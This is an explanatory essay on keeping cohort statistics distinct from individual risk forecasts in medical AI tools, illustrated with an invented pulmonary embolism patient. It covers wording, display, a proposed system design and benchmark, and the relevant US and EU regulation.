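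The resistance disappeared when the AI system only supported a human's decision, when the care was for someone else, or when the researchers described the care as personalized. The last finding is a problem for anyone who wants patients to rely on tools appropriately. A hospital could call the 18% "personalized" because the search started from the patient's age, sex and diagnosis. More people might then accept the figure, but the evidence that it applies to her would be no better.

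Even when AI only supports a doctor, the kind of support affects patients' trust. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 489 people in Germany imagined being patients in four eye consultations. In one version, software highlighted features in images of the eye and the doctor made the diagnosis. In another, the software also suggested a diagnosis. Average trust in the decision was 5.37 out of 7 with highlighting alone and 5.00 when the software also suggested a diagnosis. The suggested diagnosis also made people more worried that their individual characteristics would be overlooked, known as uniqueness neglect (3.24, compared with 2.93). Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly.

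In a second experiment, with 570 people, the same pattern appeared when the doctor looked at the software's output and the images together. The difference disappeared when the doctor examined the images first. A cohort statistic also leaves the conclusion to the doctor, so patients might accept it more readily than a risk estimate. Schaffernak and colleagues didn't test this. Such a preference could lead patients to accept the worse forecast, which here is the 18%.

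Individual estimates don't remove the problem either. In *Belief in numbers* (2013), Laura Scherer and her colleagues had 690 women use an online program that estimated each woman's risk of breast cancer. They explained the calculation to half. The explanation made women more likely to believe the program was personalized, but nearly 20% of the women still didn't believe their numbers. Their most common reason was that the estimate didn't fully account for their personal and family history.

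According to a summary by the Rogel Cancer Center, some women thought their family history made their risk higher or lower than the estimate, and others thought that having no family history should make it very low. A third cited a gut feeling that the number was wrong. WGBH's *What's My Real Cancer Risk When Online Calculators Don't Compute* (2013) notes that the calculator came from the National Cancer Institute. It asks about family history but counts only a woman's mother, sisters and daughters. A woman whose aunt and grandmother both had breast cancer would therefore have been right that the estimate left something out.

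Patients' trust in a risk estimate may depend more on their expectations than on how it was calculated. *How do women who are informed that they are at increased risk*, a review of interview studies, found that women reject estimates that don't match what they already believe about their risk. In *Illness risk representations underlying women's breast cancer risk appraisals*, a woman with a family history of cancer welcomed a low-risk result but wasn't sure she believed it. If patients judge a number by whether it fits their expectations, they may accept a poor estimate as readily as they reject a good one. Interviews can show that some patients judge estimates this way, but they can't measure how often it happens.

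Clinicians have similar doubts. According to the review *Healthcare professionals' perspectives on artificial intelligence in patient care*, they worry that AI can't account for complex cases, social circumstances or unexpected "corner cases". Some surgeons are simply confident in their own judgment. One describes the profession's attitude as "sometimes wrong, but never in doubt" in *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators in Emergency General Surgery*.

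Another surgeon in that study already knew that an operation was dangerous and asked what a calculated risk of 30% would change. That isn't necessarily under-reliance. If the patient will die without the operation and wants it, a surgeon can reasonably ignore a number that wouldn't affect the decision. Other surgeons avoided the calculators because the results would make them feel worse about operating, which is a poor reason if the patient hasn't decided and would want to know.

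### When the patient really is different

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl set out the classic case for overriding a formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would still rely on the 90% estimate. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that the data behind it contained none, but anyone can see that a broken leg makes the trip unlikely.

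The case is persuasive because the fact is certain, the formula ignores it, and its effect is large and obvious. If the invented patient's heart stopped an hour after the tool returned 9%, the doctor should abandon the 9% without waiting for a study. Her daily two-mile walks are a much weaker reason to abandon it. The formula ignores them too, but their effect on her survival is uncertain, and some of the patients behind the 9% presumably walked just as far.

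A doctor cannot tell whether a fact justifies adjusting an estimate without knowing what the estimate already includes. "She has never had cancer" is a good reason to go below the 18%, which includes women with cancer, but not below the 9%, because the formula has already used that fact. Her normal blood pressure and lack of a cancer history together take the invented estimate from 18% to 9%, which roughly halves the odds of death. A doctor who mistook the 9% for a broad cohort statistic might make the same adjustment again and arrive at about 4%, a worse forecast despite close attention to the patient.

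In a 1989 article, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that clinicians who are free to override a formula find more exceptions than really exist, and do worse than if they had kept to it. Suppose a doctor replaces the formula's 9% risk of death with 50% whenever a patient looks especially ill. Under the Brier score (the average squared error), this improves the forecasts only if more than 29.5% of those patients die, the midpoint between the two estimates. If 20% die, the doctor was right that they were in more danger than the formula implied, but raising the estimate to 50% still made the forecasts worse. Raising it to 20% would have improved them.

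Some worries about being overlooked are justified. In *To Trust or Not to Trust Your Breast Cancer Risk Calculation* (Glasgow, 2023), Scherer accepts that women can have good reasons for doubt, for example if the data under-represent their group. *Lost in digitalization* argues that data-driven medicine can systematically disregard a patient's psychology, behaviour and preferences, which it calls "personality neglect bias".

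Behaviour and preferences matter for different reasons, however. If the invented patient often forgets to take her tablets, she may be less likely to survive, and the doctor could reasonably raise the estimate. If she dreads bleeding more than most people do, she has a reason to choose differently from another woman with the same risk, but her dread doesn't affect whether the 9% is accurate.

How much uncertainty a patient can accept also depends on the decision. Riley and colleagues imagine a man whose estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he is 85 and has several other illnesses, he might decide that even a 10% risk is too low to justify a biopsy. A healthy man of 40 with the same estimate has more to gain from finding the cancer early, so he might worry about the 10% and ask for more information. Both men could be relying on the estimate appropriately.

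## Wording and display that keep the difference visible

A doctor who asks whether the invented 75-year-old woman will live three months might get the reply "Her 90-day mortality is 18% (95% interval 13% to 24%)." The numbers are correct for the search, but the sentence reads as a forecast for her. Different wording and layout could make clear that 18% is the share of past patients who died. The evidence for such changes comes mostly from research on helping patients understand risks. No trial seems to have tested whether any of them helps readers tell a cohort statistic from an individual estimate.

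### Making the group the subject

The simplest change is to write about past patients in the past tense: "Of 200 women about her age with this diagnosis, 36 died within 90 days of admission."

*Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, a review by Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, informs the international standards for decision aids, which are leaflets and websites that help patients choose between options. The reviewers prefer "Every year, 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" to "The annual chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because the second version omits the group that the 10% describes. They add that a frequency has no coherent meaning for one person, who will either have the event or not.

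Their preferred sentence, however, is in the present tense, so it is a general claim about people with pre-diabetes, whereas the past tense in "36 of 200 women died" records what happened to particular people. It is unknown whether readers notice the tense.

This wording doesn't answer the doctor's question, and a doctor in a hurry may turn it back into "her risk is 18%". Gray and colleagues warn that frequencies can lead readers to think about a population average when they have to decide what is best for one patient. The tool can reduce that danger by adding that the figure is a count and not a forecast for her.

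A message about a cohort can also have the patient as its subject. In *Envisioning the future of clinical analytics*, Sutherland, Yeung and colleagues (2020) worked with 35 experts in New South Wales to agree on a five-year vision for the use of health data. They sorted feedback to clinicians by whether it describes the patient as an individual or as part of a cohort, and by whether it arrives during the consultation or at another time. They classed "This patient is in the highest frailty decile of your patient cohort" as cohort feedback, and a warning that a patient's measurements suggest a high risk of an adverse event as individual feedback.

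A screen with those two headings would at least separate the 18% from the 9%. But the headings sort messages by what they are about, not by the evidence behind them. A risk warning under "individual" would usually come from a model built on other patients' data, and the heading could suggest that it came from this patient's data alone. The project produced a vision statement and didn't test how clinicians read the messages.

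### "100 people like you"

Many tools explain a risk by describing an imaginary group. The heart disease calculator QRISK3 shows users what to expect "in a crowd of 100 people with the same risk factors as you", and Riley and colleagues suggest similar wording for other prediction models. But doctors can use almost the same words for a cohort statistic. *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma* (Smith-Uffen, Park and colleagues, 2024) begins an explanation with "If we imagine 100 people in the same situation", and its figures come from the survival of patients in trials. Because the phrase fits both kinds of number, readers can't tell from it which one the tool has given.

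People who build these tools also mix the two. In *Improving quality of care through patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs)*, a Swedish expert describing a planned tool for patients considering joint surgery says that "patients like you generally have a 60 % chance" of improving, then immediately turns to the chances based on the patient's own answers, age and background. *Translating clinical and patient-reported data to tailored shared decision reports* describes a tool for arthritis that offers "individualized estimates" based on "the experience of similar patients" in a registry of 35,000. A patient reading such a report couldn't tell whether the software had counted similar patients or applied a formula.

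Wording is clearer when it shows whether the patients are real, as in "Of 120 women treated here, 11 died," or imaginary, as in "A formula predicts that about 9 of every 100 such women will die."

### Counts, percentages and icons

Bonner and colleagues accept either a frequency or a percentage for a single risk, as long as the group and time period are stated. Leaving out the period is risky because people tend to ignore it, so a ten-year risk looks worse than a one-year risk of the same disease. They advise against the "1 in 6" style, which makes risks seem slightly but consistently higher. People also understand and remember numbers out of 100 better than numbers out of 10,000.

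Giving the actual count for a cohort statistic also shows how many patients it is based on. "5 of 8" and "63 in 100" are about the same proportion, but only the first shows how small the group was. But counts such as "36 of 200" and "11 of 120" are hard to compare without doing the division. Giving both the count and the percentage, as in "36 of 200 (18%)", solves this, although Bonner and colleagues found no sign that combining them improves understanding in general. A model's estimate can then appear only as a percentage, so that readers don't mistake it for a count.

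This convention could also distort decisions. People tend to see a risk as higher when it is stated as a frequency, and the clinicians who read about Mr. Jones were more cautious when his risk was given as "20 out of 100". A doctor might take the 18% more seriously than the 9% just because it is also given as a number of women.

An icon array shows a risk as a grid of small figures, with some in a different colour. Bonner and colleagues recommend simple pictures of this kind for people who have trouble with numbers. Gray and colleagues see a clear benefit in icon arrays and natural frequencies (counts such as "10 out of 100"), but found that only a few of the 130 tools they reviewed used either. They also say the best format depends on the reader's skill with numbers and knowledge of health. The evidence on conveying randomness in words or pictures is weak. In the handful of studies that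 tried this, it had no significant effect on how large people thought a risk was, and it remained unclear whether it improved understanding.

An array of 100 figures has the same weakness as "100 people like you", because 18 coloured figures could represent either a search result or a model's estimate. For a search, the software could instead draw one figure for each patient found. The invented search would show 200 figures, 36 of them coloured, and a search that found only eight women would show eight. This idea is also untested, and it would not work for searches that find thousands of patients.

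### What the search counted and what it ignored

The standards for decision aids already require developers to name the group their probabilities describe. *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* scores aids from 1 to 4 on whether they specify this "reference class". Of the five aids in its table, one scored 4, three scored 3 and one scored 1.

The wording should make clear which patients the group includes. Gray and colleagues entered the details of a 54-year-old woman into a public tool for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. It returned "30.9% - low risk". That could mean that 31% of similar patients have the disorder, or that she has it on 31% of nights or for 31% of the time she is asleep. Their clearer version says that, of 100 patients "with a similar phenotype", 31 have sleep apnoea on at least some nights. This makes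 clear what the percentage counts, but the reader still has to guess what "similar" means.

For the invented search, a line under the number could read: "Women aged 70 to 80 admitted here from 2018 to 2025, with pulmonary embolism anywhere in their list of diagnoses, followed for 90 days from admission." This is already a lot to read during a consultation, so the diagnosis codes can go behind a link.

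A second line could list what the search left out: "Not used: her normal blood pressure, no history of cancer." A chart may contain hundreds of facts, and listing them all would make the two that matter hard to find. A workable rule is to list only the facts used by a tested model for the same outcome. Even a short list might encourage clinicians to adjust too far, since they tend to find more exceptions than exist.

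The tool could also rerun the search with other reasonable rules and show the results. For the invented patient, they might look like this:

| Women counted | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original search | 36 of 200 | 18% |
| Aged 65 to 84 instead of 70 to 80 | 60 of 380 | 16% |
| Pulmonary embolism as the main diagnosis | 24 of 150 | 16% |
| No history of cancer | 18 of 142 | 13% |
| Normal blood pressure | 24 of 170 | 14% |
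| Normal blood pressure and no history of cancer | 11 of 120 | 9% |

The age range and the position of the diagnosis hardly matter here, but blood pressure and cancer history matter a great deal. A doctor who saw only the 18% would not know this. Barreñada and colleagues likewise object that users of prediction models usually see only one of the many versions that developers could have built.

Showing alternatives has drawbacks too. A doctor could pick whichever figure suits a decision already made, so the hospital should fix the list of alternatives in advance. Some readers may mistake the range from 9% to 18% for a confidence interval. Comparisons can also change how people perceive a risk. Bonner and colleagues describe a study in which researchers told some people that their risk of breast cancer was above average and others that it was below average, although the risks were equivalent.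 The first group was more inclined to choose treatment to reduce their risk. Likewise, 9% may look more reassuring next to 18% than on its own.

### Showing the spread of outcomes

Experts judged treatments more accurately when Zhang and colleagues showed them how much outcomes varied as well as how precise the average was. For a yes-or-no outcome, showing the spread takes only a few more words, as in "36 women died and the other 164 had no recorded death."

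An average hides more when the question is how long someone will live. The Australian oncologist Belinda Kiely and her colleagues developed a way to turn a median survival, the time by which half of a group have died, into three scenarios. The doctor multiplies the median by a few fixed numbers:

| Scenario | Patients it describes | Multiple of the median | If the median is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
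| Worst case | The 10% who die soonest | Less than ¼ | Under 3 months |
| Most likely | The middle 50% | ½ to 2 | 6 to 24 months |
| Best case | The 10% who live longest | More than 3 | Over 36 months |

The multiples come from the survival curves of patients in cancer trials. They are roughly what one would expect if the risk of death stayed the same from month to month. The share of patients still alive at time $t$ would then be

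$$S(t) = 2^{-t/m},$$

where $m$ is the median. Under this formula, 16% of patients die before a quarter of the median, 46% die between half and twice the median, and 12.5% live more than three times as long as the median. An earlier paper, *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, compared a curve of this kind with the actual survival of patients with incurable cancer.

Nahm, Stockler and colleagues tested the method in *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer* (2022), with 33 oncologists and 222 patients who wanted to know how long they might live. For each patient, the oncologist estimated the median survival of "a group of similar patients", and a web tool calculated the scenarios. Of the patients who answered the questionnaire, 91% found the explanation helpful and 56% said it gave them hope, but 41% found it upsetting and 30% said it made them worried or anxious.

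The ranges were more reliable than the single figure. Only 27% of the oncologists' estimates were within about a third of the patient's actual survival. But 7% of patients died within their worst-case range, 51% within the most likely range and 13% within the best-case range, close to the proportions expected under the method. The other 29% fell outside all three ranges. For example, a patient with an estimated median of 12 months who died after four would fall between the worst-case and most likely ranges.

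The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that three scenarios work better than another explanation. The oncologists could base the median on published studies, a prognostic tool or their own experience. The figure for "a group of similar patients" could therefore be a doctor's individual estimate worded as a cohort statistic, without anyone having counted such a group.

The multiples also depend on the disease and its treatment. Smith-Uffen and colleagues checked them against 15 trials in advanced melanoma. A quarter of the median was a good estimate of the worst case in four of five groups on targeted drugs, but in none of ten groups on immunotherapy. When a single immunotherapy drug was the first treatment, median survival averaged 36.5 months, so the method would put the worst case at about nine months. But 10% of patients had died by 4.4 months and 25% by 10.9 months, so well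 over 10% would have died within the estimated worst-case time.

For these patients, Smith-Uffen and colleagues suggest giving the percentages still alive after one, two and five years, which were 73%, 58% and 43% for that treatment. This format would also suit the invented patient, because most women like her survive the first 90 days, so estimating a range of survival times would take years of follow-up.

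### Labelling an estimate

If the tool reports the model's 9%, the label should include the model's inputs and test results. In the invented case, it could read: "Estimate from a formula that uses age, sex, blood pressure and cancer history. In a test on 2,400 patients at three other hospitals, about 9 in 100 of those with this estimate died." If the label only said "validated", the doctor wouldn't know where the model was tested or how well it performed. The label goes out of date as patients and treatments change, so someone has to maintain it.

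The label can also show how much data supports an estimate for this kind of patient. An effective sample size does this, but readers could mistake it for a number of real people. A count from the hospital's own records is easier to understand: "120 women here matched her on all four facts, and 11 died." It also gives the doctor a rough local check on the formula.

The tool could withhold an estimate when there is too little data. Barreñada and colleagues suggest requiring an effective sample size of at least 10 as a start. This threshold is low, because an estimate of 9% that only just met it would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. An estimate could also meet the threshold even if it changes greatly with the choice of method.

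### Whether to show patients an interval

The misleading reply included an interval, and experts disagree about whether patients should see one. Michael Kattan argued against showing one in 2011, and again with Thomas Gerds in a 2021 book on risk prediction. Riley and colleagues cite both works when they concede that adding a range to a risk may often complicate the conversation unnecessarily.

There is a mathematical argument for leaving the interval out. Let $B$ be the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise have the event, and $H$ the harm of treating one who would not. If her risk $p$ is uncertain, with an average of $\bar{p}$, the expected gain from treatment is

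$$E[pB - (1-p)H] = \bar{p}B - (1-\bar{p})H.$$

Only the average appears in the result, so the width of the interval makes no difference to a doctor who has to decide now and can't get more information.

Doctors can often gather more information before deciding on treatment. Riley and colleagues imagine a patient for whom 60% of a model's plausible estimates fall on one side of the treatment threshold and 40% on the other, which might be a reason to do so. They also want guideline writers and regulators to see the uncertainty, because wide intervals can reveal that a model was built on too little data. Members of the public who advised them generally wanted to know the uncertainty in their own predictions. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend making the uncertainty available for every model, but they don't recommend that doctors present it to every patient by default. Current tools differ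 even for the same condition, as with brain injury, where the CRASH calculator shows an interval but the IMPACT calculator doesn't.

The decision aid standards have become more cautious about presenting uncertainty. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* lists an earlier version that told developers to "describe uncertainty around probabilities". Bonner and colleagues now urge caution about ranges and intervals, because people can find uncertainty about a percentage unpleasant and hard to understand, and may avoid an option just because its figures are less certain. The experiments behind this last concern used hypothetical choices, so real patients might react differently.

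*Disclosure of uncertainty in clinical practice and patients' perceptions thereof* found that oncologists conveyed uncertainty in only half of consultations, and that they mainly talked about the role of chance in a patient's outcome. Most patients seemed comfortable discussing uncertainty.

An interval around a cohort statistic can mislead doctors more than either side suggests. The 9% estimate for this woman lies outside the cohort's interval of 13% to 24%, so a doctor who read that interval as the range of plausible risks for her would rule out the better estimate. If the tool shows the interval at all, the label should make clear that the interval applies to the average among women who meet the search rules.

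### The answer rewritten

A sounder reply to the invented patient's doctor would be:

> According to the records, 36 (18%) of 200 women aged 70 to 80 admitted here with a pulmonary embolism from 2018 to 2025 died within 90 days of admission. This search did not use this patient's normal blood pressure or lack of cancer history. Of the 120 women who also had normal blood pressure and no history of cancer, 11 (9%) died. These are counts of past patients, and nobody has tested them as forecasts.

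The first sentence describes the women the search counted instead of "her mortality", and gives the doctor the denominator, the dates and the time limit. "The records show" allows for deaths the hospital never recorded. The second sentence explains why the 18% may not suit this patient, and the third gives the figure for a group more like her. Because the 9% looks more personal, the last two sentences keep the doctor from mistaking it for a tested prediction. The interval around the 18% is omitted because it would have looked like a reliable range for her. If the hospital also has the prediction model, its estimate belongs on a separate line with its own label.

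The patient needs less detail, and two percentages could confuse her. If she wants to know, the doctor could say:

> We looked at 120 women about your age who came here with a clot in the lung. Like you, they had normal blood pressure and had never had cancer. Three months later, 11 of them had died, or about 9 in every 100. As far as we know, the other 109 were alive. We can't tell which group you will be in.

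This version leaves out the 18%, which describes a group less like her, and does the arithmetic for her, as Bonner and colleagues advise. It gives the number of survivors as well as deaths. The doctor should first ask whether she wants to hear any of this. Many patients in the study by Nahm and colleagues found the numbers upsetting, even though all of them had said they wanted them.

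## Building a system that tracks which kind of answer it gives

The rewritten reply separates the count from a forecast, but that distinction can be lost when the reply is rewritten again. If a language model shortens it for a discharge summary, "36 of 200 women died" can become "mortality risk 18%". Telling the model to be careful may not help, since several of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested overgeneralized more often when the prompt asked for accuracy.

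Software is safer when it records what kind of number it has produced and keeps that record attached to the number. The design described here is a proposal. Some of its parts exist, and researchers have tested a few of them, but no published study seems to have tested the whole design.

### Sorting the question

The system begins by deciding which of the three kinds of question described earlier the doctor has asked. The kind determines where it looks:

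| Question | Kind | Where the system looks |
|---|---|---|
| "How many women like her died within 90 days?" | Description | A database search |
| "Will she live three months?" | Prediction | A validated model, if one covers her |
| "Would a clot-dissolving drug improve her chances?" | Treatment effect | Trials and other comparisons of treatments |

Some questions are ambiguous. A doctor who asks "What's the mortality at her age?" may want the death rate for that age group or this patient's own risk of death. The system can show how it has interpreted the question before it answers, so that the doctor can correct it.

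ClinQueryAgent, the query system used in Nottingham, already does something similar. Boyle and colleagues report that it sorts each request into one of five workflows and typically opens its answer by stating its plan, such as searching for hypertension, building a cohort and linking to a list of the patients. Its language model's instructions include a template for each workflow, and these templates name no diseases or drugs because a model tends to reuse whatever its examples mention. A system that sorts questions needs the same precaution, because if all its examples of predictions concern death, it may not classify "Will she be back within a month?" as a request for a prediction.

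All five workflows describe patients already in the records, so a forecast doesn't fit any of them. Boyle and colleagues say the system can't reliably answer "Find me patients who should be on the End Of Life Register" because the request calls for clinical judgment.

Stating the plan doesn't prevent every mistake. A pharmacist asked how many patients were prescribed PERT, meaning pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy, and the system counted patients taking pertuzumab, a cancer drug. Users rated only 47 of the 354 chats, 29 of them favourably, so the ratings can't show how often such errors went unnoticed.

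### Checking whether a model covers the patient

When a question calls for a prediction, the system searches a register of models that the hospital has approved. Each entry gives the model's outcome, starting point and time period, the patients it was tested on, the inputs it needs, its validation results and the date of its next review. Ordinary code compares the entry with the question and the patient's chart. The model doesn't fit if, for example, it predicts 30-day mortality and the question is about three months, or if it was tested only on outpatients and the patient is in hospital.

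If an input is missing, such as whether the patient has ever had cancer, the software should ask for it instead of assuming the answer.

The register can also include a search that has passed the same kind of validation. Its results for new patients would then be individual estimates, even though the software produces them by counting.

The language model shouldn't decide whether it can answer from its own weights, because Ren and colleagues found models' ratings of their own performance comparatively unreliable. The distribution of a model's estimates across many cases was a better guide. This distribution could help a hospital decide which uses to investigate, but Ren and colleagues don't suggest it as a substitute for testing on real outcomes when the stakes are high.

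### Offering a count or declining

If no model covers the patient, the system can offer a cohort statistic, provided it labels the number as such. It should not give a number if the search finds too few patients, the database doesn't record the outcome, or the doctor asks about a treatment that nobody has properly compared with the alternatives.

Researchers have tested whether systems that answer questions about medical records decline the unanswerable ones. EHRSQL, a 2022 benchmark based on questions from hospital staff, includes some that can't be answered from its database, and a shared task in 2024 focused on reliability. A later benchmark, EHR-SeqSQL, breaks EHRSQL's questions into sequences that are closer to a conversation. CLINSQL has a reference query for every question, so it can't show whether a system declines when it should.

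One way to reward declining is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining an answerable question and $-c$ for a wrong answer. If $q$ is the chance that an answer is correct, answering is worthwhile only when

$$q - c(1-q) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong answer loses 10 points, the system should answer only when it is more than 91% likely to be right. A system that answered every question and was right 75% of the time would average −1.75 points, which is worse than always declining.

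"Will she live three months?" is harder to handle than a typical unanswerable question. A search for a blood type that the database doesn't hold fails, but a search for women similar to the invented patient runs normally and returns 18%. The system has to recognize that this figure answers a question about the group, not about her own survival.

In 2021, Kompa, Snoek and Beam argued that medical prediction models should also be able to return "I don't know" so that a person can take a closer look. Few developers seem to have tested this in practice. Gray and colleagues reviewed 130 deployed tools and found only one with a study of how its "unsure" output affected decisions. That study checked whether the output reduced the number of missed cases.

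It is difficult for a system to choose which cases to decline. Ren and colleagues measured how well the extremeness of a language model's estimate separated its correct answers from its wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the results ranged from about 0.4 to nearly 0.9, depending on the task. So on some tasks, withholding the less extreme estimates would be no better than withholding at random.

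If the system declines to answer, the doctor may ask a general chatbot instead, which will probably produce a number from its own weights. The system should therefore explain why it declined and offer whatever it does have, such as a count or the name of a missing input.

### Attaching the type to the number

Whichever route produces the number, the software stores it in a structured record. For the invented patient, the two possible records would look like this:

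| Field | From the search | From the model |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Cohort statistic | Individual estimate |
| Value | 36 of 200 (18%) | 9% |
| Subject | Women aged 70 to 80 admitted here with pulmonary embolism, 2018 to 2025 | This patient |
| Period | 90 days from admission | 90 days from diagnosis |
| Facts used | Age, sex, diagnosis | Age, sex, diagnosis, blood pressure, cancer history |
| Relevant facts not used | Normal blood pressure, no history of cancer | None listed |
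| Tested as a forecast | No | Yes, on 2,400 patients at three other hospitals |
| Needs review when | The records or search rules change | One of her inputs changes, or the review date passes |

The code that produces the number also sets its type, and no later step can change that type. This limits the damage from misclassifying a question. If a doctor asks for a prediction and the system treats the question as a request for a description, the doctor gets a count that doesn't answer it but is still labeled correctly.

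The software then fills in a fixed sentence from the record, such as "Of 200 women aged 70 to 80 admitted here with a pulmonary embolism, 36 died within 90 days." A language model can write the text around this sentence but can't edit it. If another program summarizes the conversation or drafts a note, it also takes the sentence from the record instead of paraphrasing the last reply.

Paraphrasing a paraphrase is risky because errors accumulate. If each rewriting has a 95% chance of preserving the type of answer, and errors are independent, the chance of preserving it through four rewritings is $0.95^4$, or about 81%. Writing each paraphrase directly from the record avoids this accumulation.

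The software can safely turn 36 deaths among 200 women into 18%, or report that the other 82% had no recorded death, because both results are still cohort statistics. But if a doctor asks for the average of the 18% and the 9%, the system should decline to calculate it, because the result, 13.5%, would not describe any group that was counted or come from a tested model.

A number copied out of the software is separated from the rest of its record. A doctor may type only "18% mortality" into a letter, for example, so the displayed sentence still needs to say in words whether the figure is a cohort statistic or an individual prediction.

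### "So what are her chances?"

Suppose the invented patient's hospital has a model for 30-day mortality but none for 90 days. The doctor asks whether she will live three months. The system classifies the question as a prediction, finds that no model covers it and runs a search. It reports that no tested model is available, then gives the counts for all 200 women and for the 120 who match her more closely.

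The doctor then asks, "So what are her chances?" An ordinary chatbot could easily reply "About 18%" or "About 9%", since both numbers are already in the conversation. The question sounds like a request to restate the answer, but it asks for a forecast that the system doesn't have. The system classes it as a prediction again, finds no new model and returns to the stored record:

> We have no tested model for her 90-day risk. The closest match in our records is a group of 120 women, of whom 11 (9%) died. That figure is a count of past patients and has not been tested as a forecast for her.

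The doctor may find this frustrating, but can still decide that 9% is a reasonable estimate. If so, the software can save that estimate as the doctor's own judgment, with the count as supporting evidence. Someone who reads the note later will then know that the doctor made the forecast.

If the hospital later adds the 90-day model, the same question will return an individual estimate of 9%. The software records this estimate differently from the count, even though the percentages match. If the patient's blood pressure then drops, the software marks the estimate as out of date and reruns the model if the model allows for later measurements. It should also stop presenting the 120 women as her closest match.

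If asked whether a clot-dissolving drug would help her, the system would look for a trial in patients like her, because neither number answers that question. If it found no such trial, it would decline to give a figure. It shouldn't simply compare women in the database who did and didn't receive the drug, because doctors may have given it to the sickest patients.

### A proposed test

No benchmark described here measures whether a system distinguishes cohort statistics from individual predictions. A suitable test could use pairs of questions that differ only in phrasing, though this is also a proposal.

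CLINSQL would be a good source of questions. One question by Shen and colleagues starts from an 81-year-old woman and asks how many women aged 76 to 86, transferred from another hospital with a heart attack, returned within 30 days. It would be paired with a question that describes the same woman and asks, "Will she be readmitted within 30 days?" The database and the correct count would be the same for both.

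The testers would run each pair of questions with different tools available, because otherwise a system could get a perfect score by calling every number a count. If the system has only the database, it should answer both questions with a cohort statistic and add in the second answer that the statistic isn't a forecast. If it also has a validated model, it should answer the second question with an individual estimate. If it has neither, it should decline to answer both questions.

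After the first answer, the testers would ask the system to shorten it, write it into a note, explain it to the patient and respond to "So what are her chances?" They would report four results:

- how often the first answer has the right type
- how often the type survives each later step
- how often a count turns into a forecast
- how often the system declines a question it could have answered

The third result matters most, because a count presented as a forecast appears to have evidence that doesn't exist. The test could make the answer's type a critical item, like those in CLINSQL's checklists.

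Every number should appear in the same format, because format alone can affect readers. In most pairs, the count and the model's estimate should differ, so graders can tell which one the system used. A few pairs should have equal values, to catch systems that copy the right number but describe it wrongly. The graders shouldn't know which system wrote an answer, because that could bias the results.

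If a system turned the count into a forecast in 40 of 200 pairs, the 95% interval for its error rate would be about 15% to 26%. That is precise enough to identify a serious problem but not to rank two similar systems. The test would measure only what systems write, not whether doctors notice the difference. Researchers could study that separately by showing doctors the answers and asking whom each number describes.

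### What regulators require

US medical device rules treat risk scores differently from many other kinds of decision support, though not because of concerns about cohort statistics. The FDA's 2022 guidance gave risk scores no exemption because, according to National Law Review, the agency counted a risk probability for a specific condition as a specific output, not as support for a professional's decision. At a webinar that October, FDA staff said people are more likely to accept a single output without considering other information.

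Someone at the webinar asked about risk scores based on clinical consensus, giving the Wells score for pulmonary embolism as a time-critical example. An official replied that a separate policy already covered simple calculations routinely used in practice, and that the agency didn't intend to enforce device requirements for them.

The 2026 revision extends that approach. Software that gives a single output still fails one of the legal conditions for exemption, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is software that estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant from the patient's characteristics and published evidence. A tool that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care, would remain subject to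 enforcement.

The invented model might qualify if doctors used it to plan care over the coming weeks, but probably not if they used it to decide within minutes whether to give a clot-dissolving drug. At FDA's March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an official confirmed that the policy covers a single risk score where one is clinically appropriate. He also said that software using a large language model can meet the independent-review condition if it gives professionals enough information to check the basis for its recommendations.

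The guidance recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the inputs, the general method, the data and the validation results. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected inputs, and that developers put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available. A short sentence linked to a fuller record would fit this last recommendation.

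Following these recommendations would reveal a lot about where a number came from, but the guidance doesn't distinguish cohort statistics from individual estimates. In one example, software compares a patient who has lung disease to people of similar age, disease severity and demographics in its database. The guidance recommends explaining the analysis and its limits, but it doesn't call for a statement that the comparison isn't a forecast.

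A new database count may fit the guidance less well than a published score. The FDA expects medical information other than the patient's own to be independently verified and to omit nothing material. A search run seconds ago may not meet that standard, and the 18% omits two facts that matter. The guidance doesn't discuss such a case.

A separate set of US rules covers software for electronic health records. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these rules have required since January 2025 that users of certified software with a predictive tool have access to 31 "source attributes", including who built and paid for the tool, its intended population, its training data and its validation. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the federal health IT office, ONC, calls these the "AI model card" requirements.

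ONC is now removing the model cards, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). Its final rule eliminates 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven, whereas the proposal would have eliminated 34, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), was due for publication on October 28 and takes effect 60 days after publication, except for a few amendments that start on January 1, 2027.

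The model cards came closer than the FDA's guidance to separating the two kinds of number, because they applied only to predictive tools. A doctor who opened one would have learned that the 9% came from a model. But the card described the tool rather than each result, so it wouldn't have stopped a summary from presenting the 18% as a forecast. Hospitals can still ask for the same information when they buy software, and a register of approved models would need most of it.

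The European Union's AI Act treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk and requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act, adopted in 2024, set these duties to start in August 2027 for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. The Act doesn't distinguish between counts and forecasts, though a regulator could argue that nobody can interpret "18%" without knowing which it is.

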